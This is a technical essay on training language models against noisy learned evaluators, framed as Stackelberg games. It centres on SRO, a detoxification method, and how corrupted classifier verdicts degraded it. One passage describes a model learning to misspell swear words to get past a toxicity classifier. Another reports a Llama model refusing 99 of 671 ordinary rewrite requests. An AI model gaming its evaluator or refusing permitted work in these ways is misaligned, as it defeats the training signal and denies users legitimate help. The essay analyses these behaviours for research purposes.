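# Leader-follower training with a noisy learned evaluator

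## Leaders, followers and evaluators that make mistakes

In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a move, and the other, the follower, sees it and responds. The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described such games in 1934 to model competing firms, and machine-learning researchers have since applied the idea to training language models. The leader is often the language model, and the follower is a second model that grades its output. The grader may be a classifier that labels sentences toxic or harmless, or a model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. An *evaluator* is any learned model whose judgement serves as a training signal. Evaluators learn from a limited set of examples, so they misjudge some cases, and these errors become part of the leader's training signal.

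### Two roads and a toll

A road operator earns little if the toll is too low or so high that drivers avoid the road. *Monte Carlo Optimization for Solving Multilevel Stackelberg Games* (2023) lists this among the field's well-known problems, and *A Diagnostic Framework for Implementation Risk in Bilevel Decision Problems* (2026) works through a version small enough to solve by hand. Two parallel roads lead to the same place, and before any toll, the first costs a driver 1.0 and the second 1.2. We simplify further by putting a toll on only the first road. The driver compares 1.0 plus the toll with 1.2 and takes the cheaper road. This is the driver's *best response*, the choice that is optimal by the follower's own objective, given what the leader has done. At a toll of 0.15, all drivers take the first road and the operator earns 0.15 from each, but at 0.25 they all take the second road and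 the operator earns nothing.

The best toll therefore lies a hair under 0.2, and the operator can find it by predicting the response. The prediction has to be good, though. An operator who believes that the second road costs 1.25 will charge 0.24, say, and lose every driver. At exactly 0.2 the driver is indifferent, any split of the traffic is optimal, and the income depends on how the tie falls. (Some definitions of equilibrium exist precisely to protect a leader from slightly wrong responses.)

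In mathematical form the game is a *bilevel optimisation problem*, one optimisation problem nested inside another:

$$\min_x F(x, y^*(x)) \quad \text{where} \quad y^*(x) \in \arg\min_y g(x, y)$$

Here x is the toll, y the driver's route and g the driver's total cost. F is the operator's income, negated because the convention is to minimise. Shen, Yang and Chen (2024) explain in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* that the inner problem acts as a constraint on the outer one. The leader may pick any x, but y must solve the follower's problem at that x. Changing x therefore affects F both directly, because a higher toll brings in more per driver, and indirectly, because it changes what drivers do. The gradient that counts both effects is the *hypergradient*, which matters a good deal once both levels are learning.

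### Where the evaluator sits

Most of the work on language models starts from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns from their choices to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. The language model, which this literature calls the *policy*, then trains to write answers that score highly. It isn't obvious which model moves first, and some researchers treat the reward model as the leader while others treat the policy as the leader.

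In the first arrangement, the evaluator is the follower. Xie, Li and Zhu (2024), in *Learning from Response not Preference*, train a language model to rewrite toxic sentences politely. The model commits to a rewrite, and a toxicity classifier responds with a verdict. According to the survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), STA-RLHF uses the same order of play but replaces the classifier with a reward model. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, call this order the natural one. In their game, the policy commits to its parameters, and the reward model responds by retraining on judgements of the policy's current outputs.

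In the second arrangement, the evaluator instead supplies the signal on which the follower trains. In *PARL*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) choose the parameters of a reward in the outer problem and train a policy to maximise that reward in the inner problem. The leader is the reward designer, and the outer objective measures how well the reward predicts human choices between behaviours that the trained policy produces. They criticise ordinary RLHF for ignoring the dependence of those behaviours on the policy when it fits the reward. Shen and colleagues formulate RLHF with the same leader and follower. In a more recent variant, *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), a provider has a model of a user's preferences but may give the language model a different reward, after predicting how the language model will respond to it. If the provider learned the preference model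 from the user's past data, the leader's own goal can contain mistakes, as can the signal.

How an evaluator's error reaches the leader depends on the evaluator's role. If the evaluator is the follower, its verdict is the follower's response, so a wrong verdict directly affects the leader's loss. If the evaluator supplies the follower's reward, the error first shapes the follower's policy and reaches the leader only through that policy's behaviour. A follower that optimises hard can turn a small flaw in the reward into a large change in behaviour.

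### What freezing the evaluator does to the game

The classifier in the detoxification work is a support vector machine, a simple kind of model that draws a boundary between two classes. Xie and colleagues trained it beforehand on sentences that people had labelled, and left it unchanged while the language model learned. It is a *frozen evaluator*, and freezing takes most of the game out of the game. Write θ for the weights of the language model (the leader's decision), f_θ(x) for its rewrite of an input sentence x, c for the classifier and u for the leader's cost. The leader's problem is then

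$$\min_\theta \sum_x u\big(x, c(f_\theta(x))\big)$$

and nothing in it remains for the follower to solve. The verdict changes when the rewrite changes, but the rule behind the verdict never does. This is ordinary optimisation against a fixed scoring function.

Gauthier and colleagues make the same point by splitting the leader's gradient into two parts. The first is the standard policy gradient, which treats the reward model as static. The second, which they call the parameter-steering gradient, accounts for how the policy's current answers will change the reward model when it is next retrained. If the reward model is never retrained, the second part is zero. According to their analysis, retraining alone does not solve the problem, because a policy that ignores the second part can produce training data that reinforce the reward model's errors.

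Xie and colleagues treat the trained classifier as the follower's best-response map, which seems generous. They give the classifier the objective of reporting the true style of a text, so the best response to a toxic sentence is always "toxic", and a classifier that gives it any other label has failed to best-respond. The leader therefore faces an approximation to the best response, which is good near the sentences the classifier was trained on and of unknown quality elsewhere.

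Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, point out that a policy being optimised drifts towards answers that the evaluator overvalues, so the evaluator's errors grow in importance rather than average out. They expect this especially when the evaluator stays fixed throughout training.

### Kinds of error

An evaluator that either accepts or rejects each output can make two kinds of mistake. A *false pass* is a bad output that it accepts, and a *false fail* is a good output that it rejects. Accuracy counts both together, so it doesn't show how many of each an evaluator makes. Suppose a language model writes ten sentences, six good and four bad, and two evaluators each judge eight of the ten correctly.

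| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Good outputs accepted | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Bad outputs accepted | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Correct verdicts | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Share of accepted outputs that are bad | 25% | 0% |
| Share of rejected outputs that are good | 0% | 33% |

Which kind of mistake does more harm depends on how the training method uses the evaluator's verdicts. If the language model learns only by imitating accepted outputs, A is worse than B, because a quarter of the outputs A accepts are bad, while B accepts fewer outputs but all of them are good. If training also makes rejected outputs less likely, B does harm too, because a third of the outputs it rejects are good.

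The mix of good and bad outputs also affects how to interpret an evaluator's accuracy. The toxicity classifier of Xie and colleagues was right on 98.6% of its test sentences, but its dataset held over 120,000 non-toxic sentences and 14,000 toxic ones, so a classifier that called everything non-toxic would have scored about 90%. Suppose the test sentences had the same mix. If all the mistakes were toxic sentences labeled non-toxic, the classifier would have missed some 13% of the toxic sentences. If all the mistakes were non-toxic sentences labeled toxic, it would have missed none. The accuracy figure is consistent with both cases. The mix will also be very different when the classifier judges the outputs of a language model whose inputs are all toxic.

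Errors of either kind can also be random or systematic. An error is *random* if its probability does not depend on the particular output, given whether that output is good or bad. It is *systematic* if it recurs on recognisable kinds of output. Evaluator A's two false passes could be either. If A accepts any bad sentence with probability one half, a language model gains nothing by changing how it phrases its insults. But perhaps the two bad sentences that passed were the two with a misspelled swear word, and A accepts every such sentence. A language model can then learn to misspell all its swear words, which gets all four bad sentences accepted and lowers A's accuracy from eight in ten to six in ten, even though A itself has not changed.

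Counting errors on the original ten sentences does not distinguish the two versions of A. Telling them apart requires checking which outputs got through, or running a new test on what the language model writes after training.

For evaluators that compare two answers, the natural error is a reversal, where people prefer one answer and the evaluator ranks the other higher. Formenti and colleagues count a reversal only if the human preference is clear, meaning that the true preference probability is more than a margin ε away from one half. A suitable ε excludes reversals that hardly matter, such as an estimate of 49% when 51% of people prefer the first answer, but still counts an estimate of 40% when the true figure is 90%.

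### Preference pairs and DPO

Language models are trained on comparisons of this kind using *preference pairs*, each consisting of two outputs for the same input, with one marked as better. RLHF fits a reward model to the pairs and then runs reinforcement learning against it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that skips the separate reward model. The loss in the detoxification work is based on DPO.

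The derivation is short. Let x be the input, y_w the preferred output and y_l the other one. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons, assumes that each output has a reward r and that people prefer y_w with probability σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. RLHF looks for the policy π with the highest expected reward, less a penalty of strength β for straying from a reference model π_ref, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. The exact solution is known: π(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Take logarithms, solve for r, and the reward turns into an expression in the policy itself,

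$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The normalising term Z(x) is expensive to compute, but it depends only on the input. It cancels as soon as one reward is subtracted from another, and Bradley–Terry needs only the difference. What remains is a loss that contains no reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

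The *implicit reward* is β log(π_θ/π_ref). It is positive for outputs that are more likely under the trained model than under the reference model, and negative for outputs that are less likely.

A gradient step raises the log-probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l. Its size scales with a weight, σ(implicit reward of y_l − implicit reward of y_w), which is large when the model ranks the pair the wrong way round. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and the weight is 0.5. If β = 1 and training has doubled the probability of y_w and halved that of y_l, the weight drops to 0.2, because the model has mostly learned this pair. If training had instead halved the probability of y_w and doubled that of y_l, the weight would be 0.8.

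This weighting is sensible when the labels are right. When the evaluator has swapped the two outputs, the step goes in the wrong direction, and it is largest where the model had the ranking right. In the example, a swapped copy of a pair that the model has mostly learned has weight 0.8, as much as four correct copies at 0.2 each. If one label in five is swapped at random, the correct and swapped copies cancel out at that point, and the model stops learning from that pair. It still prefers the better output, but less strongly than it would with clean labels. If the evaluator swaps the labels on every pair of a certain kind, no correct copies offset the errors, and the model learns the reverse of what people want.

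DPO thus removes the reward model but keeps any errors in the labels. It is also closely related to the bilevel problem. Shen and colleagues note that in a simple case, with one decision per episode and a penalty for deviating from the reference model, one can solve the inner problem of RLHF exactly. Substituting that solution into the outer problem gives the DPO objective, except that the bilevel version draws its pairs from the current policy, while DPO takes them from a fixed dataset.

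A pass-or-fail classifier is awkward to use with DPO because it yields a preference pair only when one text passes and the other fails. A toxic sentence and a rewrite that is still toxic get the same label, so neither counts as better. Xie and colleagues changed the DPO loss to handle this case.

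## A detoxification model trained on a classifier's verdicts

Stackelberg response optimization (SRO), which Xie and colleagues published in October 2024, trains a language model to rewrite toxic sentences without using parallel data, which are toxic sentences paired with polite versions written by people. Such pairs were scarce, but comments that people had labelled toxic or non-toxic were plentiful. SRO uses those labels to train a classifier, the *screener*, and then uses the screener's verdicts to train the language model.

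The language model is a version of the text-to-text model T5 that can already paraphrase. At each step it receives a toxic sentence x and generates a rewrite y. The screener turns y into TF-IDF features, which are word counts weighted toward rarer words, and a support vector machine (SVM) uses them to pass or fail y. The verdict determines which of two losses applies, and a gradient step on that loss updates the model.

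### Two losses for two verdicts

A failed rewrite has the same label as its input, so DPO has no pair to learn from. Xie and colleagues call this problem incomplete preference, and SRO is meant to solve it.

Xie and colleagues are partly responsible for this problem. An SVM computes a signed distance from its boundary before it reports a class. SRO discards this distance, though one could use it to rank two toxic sentences. Such a ranking might not mean much, since the SVM learned to separate two classes and not to grade degrees of toxicity, but they don't test it.

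With f_θ for the model being trained and f_ref for the model before fine-tuning, DPO's implicit reward is

$$h_\theta(y|x) = \beta \log \frac{f_\theta(y|x)}{f_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

On a pass, SRO applies the DPO loss with y as the preferred output and the toxic input x as the other one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pass}} = -\log \sigma\big(h_\theta(y|x) - h_\theta(x|x)\big)$$

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{pass}} = -\beta\,\sigma\big(h_\theta(x|x) - h_\theta(y|x)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log f_\theta(y|x) - \nabla_\theta \log f_\theta(x|x)\big]$$

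The expression f_θ(x|x) looks odd, but it is just the probability that the model copies its input word for word. A descent step therefore makes the successful rewrite more likely and copying less likely. On a fail, SRO keeps only the half of DPO that concerns the worse output:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fail}} = -\log \sigma\big(-h_\theta(y|x)\big)$$

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{fail}} = \beta\,\sigma\big(h_\theta(y|x)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log f_\theta(y|x)$$

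This step lowers the probability of y. Because the probabilities sum to one, some other outputs become more likely, but the loss does not favour a polite replacement over another toxic one.

Xie and colleagues give the example input "this whole article is bullshit", which their model rewrites as "This whole article is not that good." Suppose the screener passes this rewrite. The weight σ in the gradient starts at 0.5, as in DPO. Suppose training then raises the log-probability of the rewrite by 2 and lowers that of copying the input by 3. Xie and colleagues set β to 0.01, so the implicit rewards are 0.02 and −0.03, and the weight is σ(−0.05), or about 0.49. The weight has barely changed, even though the odds of the rewrite against copying have improved by a factor of about 150.

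Now suppose the model had written "This entire article is bullshit" and the screener had failed it. The weight again starts at 0.5, and the step makes that sentence less likely, but it doesn't teach the model to write "not that good" instead. If the model next writes "This whole article is crap", it needs another fail to make that sentence less likely too.

### When the fail loss levels off

In principle, the weight σ(h_θ(y|x)) shrinks as a failed rewrite becomes less likely, so the model stops training on rewrites it has already learned to avoid. With β at 0.01, the weight takes a very long time to shrink that far.

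| Fall in the log-probability of the failed rewrite | Its probability, relative to the start | Weight at β = 0.01 | Weight at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1 in 148 | 0.49 | 0.007 |
| 100 | about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.27 | practically 0 |
| 300 | about 5 × 10⁻¹³¹ | 0.05 | practically 0 |

The weight only falls to about half its initial value once the log-probability has dropped by 100. For a rewrite of ten tokens (words or pieces of words), each token would have to become 22,000 times less likely on average. (The factor β in front of both gradients also makes the steps smaller, but it does so equally for passes and fails and acts much like a lower learning rate.)

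*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses SRO's fail loss, multiplied by 2/β, for unlearning, or making a model forget particular training examples. The paper shows that as β goes to zero, the gradient of this loss becomes that of gradient ascent, which keeps pushing down the log-probability of the unwanted text at a constant rate. In the paper's experiments, gradient ascent soon made the model produce gibberish. The paper also proves that, in a simple logistic model, the weights move away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under its own loss. At β = 0.01, after the log-probability has fallen by 5, the gradient's weight is still 97.5% of its gradient-ascent value, so SRO's fail loss gets little of that protection in the range where training probably takes place.

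SRO may still work despite this. Zhang and colleagues train repeatedly on a fixed set of texts, whereas SRO gets a verdict on whatever the model currently writes. Once a failed rewrite is 148 times less likely, the model will rarely produce it again, so training mostly stops lowering its probability. The pass loss also gives SRO a direction. But because β is small, the reference model does little to keep the language model close to it.

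### The 2024 comparison

The labelled comments came from the public Jigsaw Toxic Comment Classification Challenge dataset. Xie and colleagues trained the screener on 95% of it and tested it on the rest. They then fine-tuned T5 on the toxic sentences for 15 epochs, with a batch size of 16, a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and weight decay of 0.01. If they used all 14,000 toxic sentences, the screener returned about 210,000 verdicts over the run.

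Three other learned models scored the result. Style accuracy (STA) is the share of outputs that a classifier based on the language model RoBERTa labels non-toxic. That classifier also learned from Jigsaw data, so mistakes in the Jigsaw labels can affect both the training signal and the final score. Content similarity (SIM) is the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the input and the rewrite. Fluency (FL) is the share of outputs that a third model labels grammatical. The overall metric, J, is the product of the three.

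Xie and colleagues took most of the comparison from a table in *ParaDetox* (Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues, 2022), which exactly matches their rows for other systems. Logacheva and colleagues had paid crowd workers to write polite versions of more than 12,000 toxic sentences. Their best model was BART, another text-to-text model, trained on those pairs. Xie and colleagues left it out, but the table below includes it. The last column gives the share of 200 rewrites that human assessors found non-toxic, faithful and fluent.

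| System | STA | SIM | FL | J | Good on all three, by human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.66 | – |
| BART trained on parallel data | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| SRO | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.66 | – |
| ParaGeDi (paraphraser steered by style models) | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| CondBERT (replaces toxic words) | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
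| Delete (removes swear words) | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

SRO had the best J among systems trained without parallel data, and it equalled the human reference. Its style accuracy was lower than that of ParaGeDi or CondBERT, but it made up for this in similarity and fluency. Leaving out BART is defensible if the comparison covers only methods that don't use parallel data. But Logacheva and colleagues paid only about $0.07 for each parallel pair, and BART reached a J of 0.62 after training on just 1,000 pairs.

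The human ratings are a bigger problem for the comparison. ParaGeDi and CondBERT tie on J, yet assessors approved more than twice as many of ParaGeDi's rewrites. Delete also beat CondBERT in the human ratings, despite a much lower J. Logacheva and colleagues conclude that the automatic and manual joint scores hardly correlate, although they rated only five systems. Xie and colleagues give no human ratings of SRO, so it is unclear whether its lead of 0.04 reflects rewrites that people would prefer.

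The claim "matches human performance" also needs some care, because the human rewrites lose most of their points on similarity. On that metric, copying the toxic sentence scores a perfect 1.00, and rewording an insult thoroughly lowers the score.

Xie and colleagues don't say which sentences they used to score SRO. They probably used the 671 ParaDetox test sentences, since the other rows are identical. If they didn't, the ranking means little. Some ParaDetox sentences also come from Jigsaw comments, so SRO may have trained on a few of the test inputs, though not on their polite versions.

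### What passes and fails each contribute

Xie and colleagues removed parts of the loss to see which ones mattered. When they trained only on rewrites that passed, J dropped from 0.66 to 0.51, and style accuracy from 0.86 to 0.71. The drop in J is almost a quarter of the score, though they describe the margin as small. The model seems to learn something from failed rewrites even without a better text to compare them with. But part of the gap could arise because a model that skips every fail also makes fewer updates, especially early on, when most rewrites presumably fail.

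The other change did far more damage. They kept both verdicts but removed the copying term from the pass loss, so a pass raised the probability of y without lowering that of x. J fell to 0.20 and style accuracy to 0.34, even though this version still makes passing rewrites more likely and failing ones less likely. Similarity fell to 0.67, so the rewrites strayed further from their inputs while two thirds of them remained toxic. Fluency was still 0.88, so the rewrites weren't the gibberish that Zhang and colleagues saw with gradient ascent.

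Xie and colleagues take the result to show that a direct preference teaches the model more than a verdict alone. A plausible reason is that a paraphraser's easiest mistake is to leave the toxic words in place, and lowering the probability of copying counters that. But they don't report how T5 scored before fine-tuning. If its style accuracy was already about 0.34, the weakened version learned almost nothing. If it was lower, even the weakened version improved on the original model. They also give only one set of scores for each variant, with no measure of how much scores vary between runs.

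### Detoxification since 2024

The J of 0.66 is no longer a leading result. In *Text Detoxification*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reached 0.696 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.683 with Qwen2.5 7B on the ParaDetox test set. In their own scoring, the older BART model got 0.678 and the human rewrites got 0.654. They first fine-tuned each model on a filtered fifth of the ParaDetox pairs, then trained it by reinforcement learning. For each toxic sentence, the model writes several candidate rewrites, and the training favours those whose reward is above the group's average.

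Their reward also comes from frozen evaluators, but it is graded. It adds a classifier's estimated probability that the rewrite is non-toxic to a measure of the rewrite's similarity to the original. Two toxic rewrites can therefore get different rewards, so the missing-preference problem doesn't arise. The similarity term also penalises harmless sentences unrelated to the input. SRO's screener cannot do this because it only receives the rewrite.

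Parallel data remained useful. Llama scored 0.30 with instructions alone and 0.53 after reinforcement learning without any pairs, partly because it refused to answer for 99 of the 671 sentences. Fine-tuning on pairs before reinforcement learning raised the score to nearly 0.70. Such pairs have also become easier to get. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) cites two papers on using language models instead of crowd workers to write them.

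The trained Llama model does worse on unfamiliar text. Its style accuracy was 96% on ParaDetox but 71% on a second dataset, which contains web addresses, usernames and emojis. Yu and colleagues also report that the model handles implicit toxicity poorly, meaning sentences that are hurtful but contain no offensive words.

Other systems use a classifier's verdict at inference time. *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025* (2025), an entry in a shared task covering fifteen languages, rewrites text repeatedly and uses a classifier to decide whether to accept the result. A wrong verdict there affects one sentence, whereas in SRO it changes the model's weights.

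The quality of these systems is harder to judge than their precise scores suggest. In *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, Protasov, Babakov and colleagues (2025) compared automatic metrics with human judgements of 20 systems in nine languages. The usual fluency measure in multilingual work, which counts the character strings an output shares with a human rewrite, had almost no correlation with human ratings in five of the languages, including English. SRO's J uses a different fluency measure, so this finding doesn't apply to it directly, and J scores from the two lines of work aren't comparable. But SRO does measure toxicity with a single classifier, a practice Protasov and colleagues criticise because the score then depends on that classifier's biases. They think the field still has no generally accepted automatic evaluation that agrees well with human judgements.

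### Is SRO a Stackelberg game?

The screener is frozen, and no gradient passes through it. It gives each finished sentence a verdict of 0 or 1. SRO treats this verdict as a constant that selects the loss, so its gradient lacks the indirect part of a hypergradient. A rewrite that barely fails is treated the same as one that is grossly abusive.

A list of banned words, or a person pressing one of two buttons, could replace the SVM without any other change to the algorithm. Any fixed scoring rule can be described as a follower whose best response is the score, so calling the SVM a follower doesn't by itself make SRO a game.

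The game as Xie and colleagues state it also has undesirable solutions. They first describe the leader's cost as 0 or 1, depending on whether the rewrite passes. A model that answers every insult with "Thank you for your comment" would pass every time and be optimal. SRO avoided this, as its high similarity score shows, mostly because it started from a model that already paraphrased and because of whatever constraint the reference model imposes at such a small β.

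In two other methods, the follower makes a choice by solving its own optimisation problem, which depends on what the leader does. The follower in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* is a second policy that responds to the leader's output. In *Stackelberg Self-Annotation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the follower is a worst-case distribution of preferences.

The leader-follower framing is still useful in SRO. The model moves first, so the screener judges the model's current outputs, whereas standard DPO uses a dataset collected beforehand. The framing also treats a misclassification as a failure to best-respond. Xie and colleagues then caused such failures deliberately by overriding the screener's verdicts at fixed rates.

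## What happened when the classifier's verdicts were corrupted

Xie and colleagues trained SRO eight more times, overriding some of the SVM screener's verdicts in each run. In four runs, which they call *relaxation*, they added false passes by automatically passing each rewrite with probability 10, 20, 50 or 70%, whatever it contained. Otherwise, the rewrite got the SVM's verdict. In the other four, which they call *overkill*, they added false fails by automatically failing rewrites with the same probabilities.

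| Verdicts used in training | Style accuracy | Similarity | Fluency | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM only | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Relaxation, 10% | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| Relaxation, 20% | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Relaxation, 50% | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Relaxation, 70% | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| Overkill, 10% | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| Overkill, 20% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.24 |
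| Overkill, 50% | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Overkill, 70% | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.20 |

Most of the drop in J came with the first 10% of corruption. Relaxation lowered J by 0.28 at 10%, and raising the rate to 70% lowered it by only another 0.12. Overkill lowered J by 0.36 at 10% and by another 0.10 at 70%.

The drop in style accuracy accounts for most of the fall in J in every run. Because J is a product, its fall on a logarithmic scale is the sum of the falls of its three factors. On that scale, style accuracy contributes 81 to 89% of the fall under relaxation and 71 to 80% under overkill. Similarity contributes most of the rest, and its share is about twice as large under overkill. At 10% corruption, style accuracy is almost the same under both kinds, at 0.53 and 0.50. Overkill has the lower J mainly because similarity drops to 0.67, compared with 0.78 under relaxation.

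The models trained on corrupted verdicts kept rewording their inputs in fluent English instead of going back to copying them word for word, which scores 1.00 on similarity and 0.02 on style accuracy. But between 47% and 67% of their rewrites were still toxic, and they were less faithful to the original than the clean run's.

Xie and colleagues conclude that the screener's credibility is extremely important. They think that misleading preference pairs keep the model from converging and that correcting what it wrongly learned takes extra training. This reasonably explains why J fell, but not why so much of the fall came at 10%.

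### A 10% override is not a 10% error rate

An override only causes an error if it contradicts the correct verdict. Let q be the share of rewrites that are truly non-toxic, and assume for now that the SVM makes no mistakes of its own. Under relaxation at rate r, all the non-toxic rewrites pass, and so does a fraction r of the toxic ones. The share of passes that are false is then

$$\frac{r(1-q)}{q + r(1-q)}$$

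If the model produces 1,000 rewrites and 200 are non-toxic, those 200 pass. The 10% relaxation also lets through 80 of the 800 toxic ones, so 80 of the 280 passes, or 29%, are false. If only 50 rewrites are non-toxic, 95 of the 145 passes, or 66%, are false.

Overkill is the opposite error, in which the classifier fails non-toxic rewrites. With 200 non-toxic rewrites, a 10% overkill rate wrongly fails 20 of them. If another 800 rewrites are failed correctly, only 2.4% of all fails are false.

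| Truly non-toxic rewrites | Wrong verdicts, 10% relaxation | False share of passes | Wrong verdicts, 10% overkill | False share of fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 66% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 8% | 29% | 2% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 5% | 9% | 5% | 9% |
| 86% | 1.4% | 1.6% | 8.6% | 38% |

The last row uses the clean run's final style accuracy. A paraphraser that has not yet learned to detoxify probably starts much further up the table. Relaxation therefore causes most of its errors early, while overkill causes few at first and more as the model improves. Overkill still lowered J more at every rate, which suggests that a false fail does more harm than a false pass, at least early in training. Xie and colleagues similarly conclude from the comparison that passes, which come with a complete preference pair, help the model more than fails do.

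The base rate may also explain part of the shape of the relaxation curve. At q = 0.2, 29% of passes are false at 10% relaxation, then 44%, 67% and 74% at the higher rates. This share rises fast and levels off, much as J falls fast and levels off, which is roughly what one would expect if the model learns mostly from passes. The same reasoning doesn't work for overkill. The share of fails that are false goes from 2.4% to 4.8%, 11% and 15%, nearly in proportion to the overkill rate, yet J fell even more abruptly than under relaxation.

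The SVM also makes mistakes of its own. If its test data had the same class mix as the full dataset, it could be missing up to about 13% of toxic comments. In that worst case, 10% relaxation would raise the share of toxic rewrites that pass from 13% to 22%, and it is hard to see why J would be 0.66 at 13% but fall to 0.38 at 22%. The SVM may be far more accurate than the worst case. Alternatively, its mistakes may have done harm that the style accuracy scores don't show, because the classifier that measures style accuracy was also trained on Jigsaw data and may miss the same sentences. Measuring the SVM's accuracy on the rewrites themselves would help to decide between these explanations, but nobody has done so.

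### What the average training step predicts

One can work out how much random overrides should slow the training down. At the first step, the weight σ in both of SRO's losses is 0.5. With a correct screener, the toxic rewrite "This entire article is bullshit" always fails, and each fail pushes its log-probability down. Under 10% relaxation, nine verdicts out of ten push it down and one pushes it up by the same amount, which leaves eight net pushes instead of ten. In general, the average step for a toxic rewrite y is

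$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\Big[(1-2r)\,\nabla_\theta \log f_\theta(y|x) + r\,\nabla_\theta \log f_\theta(x|x)\Big]$$

and the average step for a non-toxic rewrite under overkill at rate r is

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\Big[(1-2r)\,\nabla_\theta \log f_\theta(y|x) - (1-r)\,\nabla_\theta \log f_\theta(x|x)\Big]$$

The second term in each expression is the push against copying the input. The push on the misjudged rewrite itself shrinks by the factor 1 − 2r:

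| Override rate | Push on a misjudged kind of rewrite, relative to correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 |
| 20% | 0.6 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 70% | −0.4 |

So 10% noise should weaken the push by a fifth, and only a rate above 50% should reverse it.

Even this probably overstates the effect, because each kind of override misjudges only one kind of rewrite. Under 10% relaxation, toxic rewrites get a push of −0.8 instead of −1, but non-toxic ones still get the full +1. The model's probabilities sum to one, so giving every rewrite the same extra push changes nothing on average. Only the difference between the two pushes matters, and that falls from 2 to 1.8, or by a tenth. The general factor is 1 − r. At 70% relaxation, toxic rewrites get a push of +0.4 and non-toxic ones +1, so the model should still learn to prefer the non-toxic ones, at 30% of the normal speed. (This assumes that the model draws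 its rewrites at random from its own distribution. If it always produces its likeliest rewrite, the factor 1 − 2r is the better guide.)

Under overkill, the push against copying also shrinks by a factor of 1 − r, so the average step is the clean step multiplied by 1 − r. This scaling should hold well beyond the first step, because β is so small that the weights stay close to 0.5 for a long time. A run with 10% overkill should then resemble a clean run with a learning rate of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 2 × 10⁻⁵, or one that stopped after about 13.5 of its 15 epochs. It seems very unlikely that the last epoch and a half raised J from 0.30 to 0.66.

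### Possible reasons for the abrupt drop

The averages imply a gradual decline, but Xie and colleagues found an abrupt one. Several hypotheses could explain the difference, but nobody has tested them.

The two kinds of error may affect training differently. If "This entire article is bullshit" passes by mistake, the pass loss makes it more likely and makes the input, "this whole article is bullshit", less likely. Both sentences contain the insult, so the pushes on that word largely cancel. The model mostly learns to replace "whole" with "entire", which is useless, but it also learns to avoid copying. If "This whole article is not that good" fails by mistake, the fail loss suppresses a good rewrite, and there is no longer a push against copying. This would explain why overkill did more harm than relaxation and lowered similarity more, but both effects should be small at 10%.

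A second possible cause is the fail loss, which hardly levels off at β = 0.01. A good rewrite that has been failed by mistake several times is still pushed down at nearly full strength the next time. However, a small β also helps when labels are wrong. Ordinary DPO gives a swapped label more weight the better the model has learned the pair, while at β = 0.01 right and wrong verdicts get almost the same weight throughout.

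The curve may flatten because J had reached its floor. Overkill at 50% and 70% gave style accuracies of 0.35 and 0.33, similarities of 0.66 and 0.67, and fluencies of 0.90 and 0.91. The ablation that removed the copying term from the pass loss ended at 0.34, 0.67 and 0.88. Three quite different changes to the training gave almost the same scores, which makes sense if the paraphraser scored about that before training. On this reading, the model with 20% overkill, at a style accuracy of 0.39, had learned very little. Scoring the untrained model would settle this.

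Finally, the training may be unstable. Each setting has only one set of scores, with no error bars and no mention of repeated runs. Chance alone is a poor explanation for the corrupted runs' scores, because all eight did much worse than the clean run and J never rises as the rate increases. But if Xie and colleagues chose their settings by looking at the clean run's results, its 0.66 may owe something to luck. A typical clean run might score lower, which would make the curve much smoother. Five clean runs with different random seeds would largely settle this, and they would take little compute because T5 is small by current standards.

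### Missing verdicts and wrong verdicts

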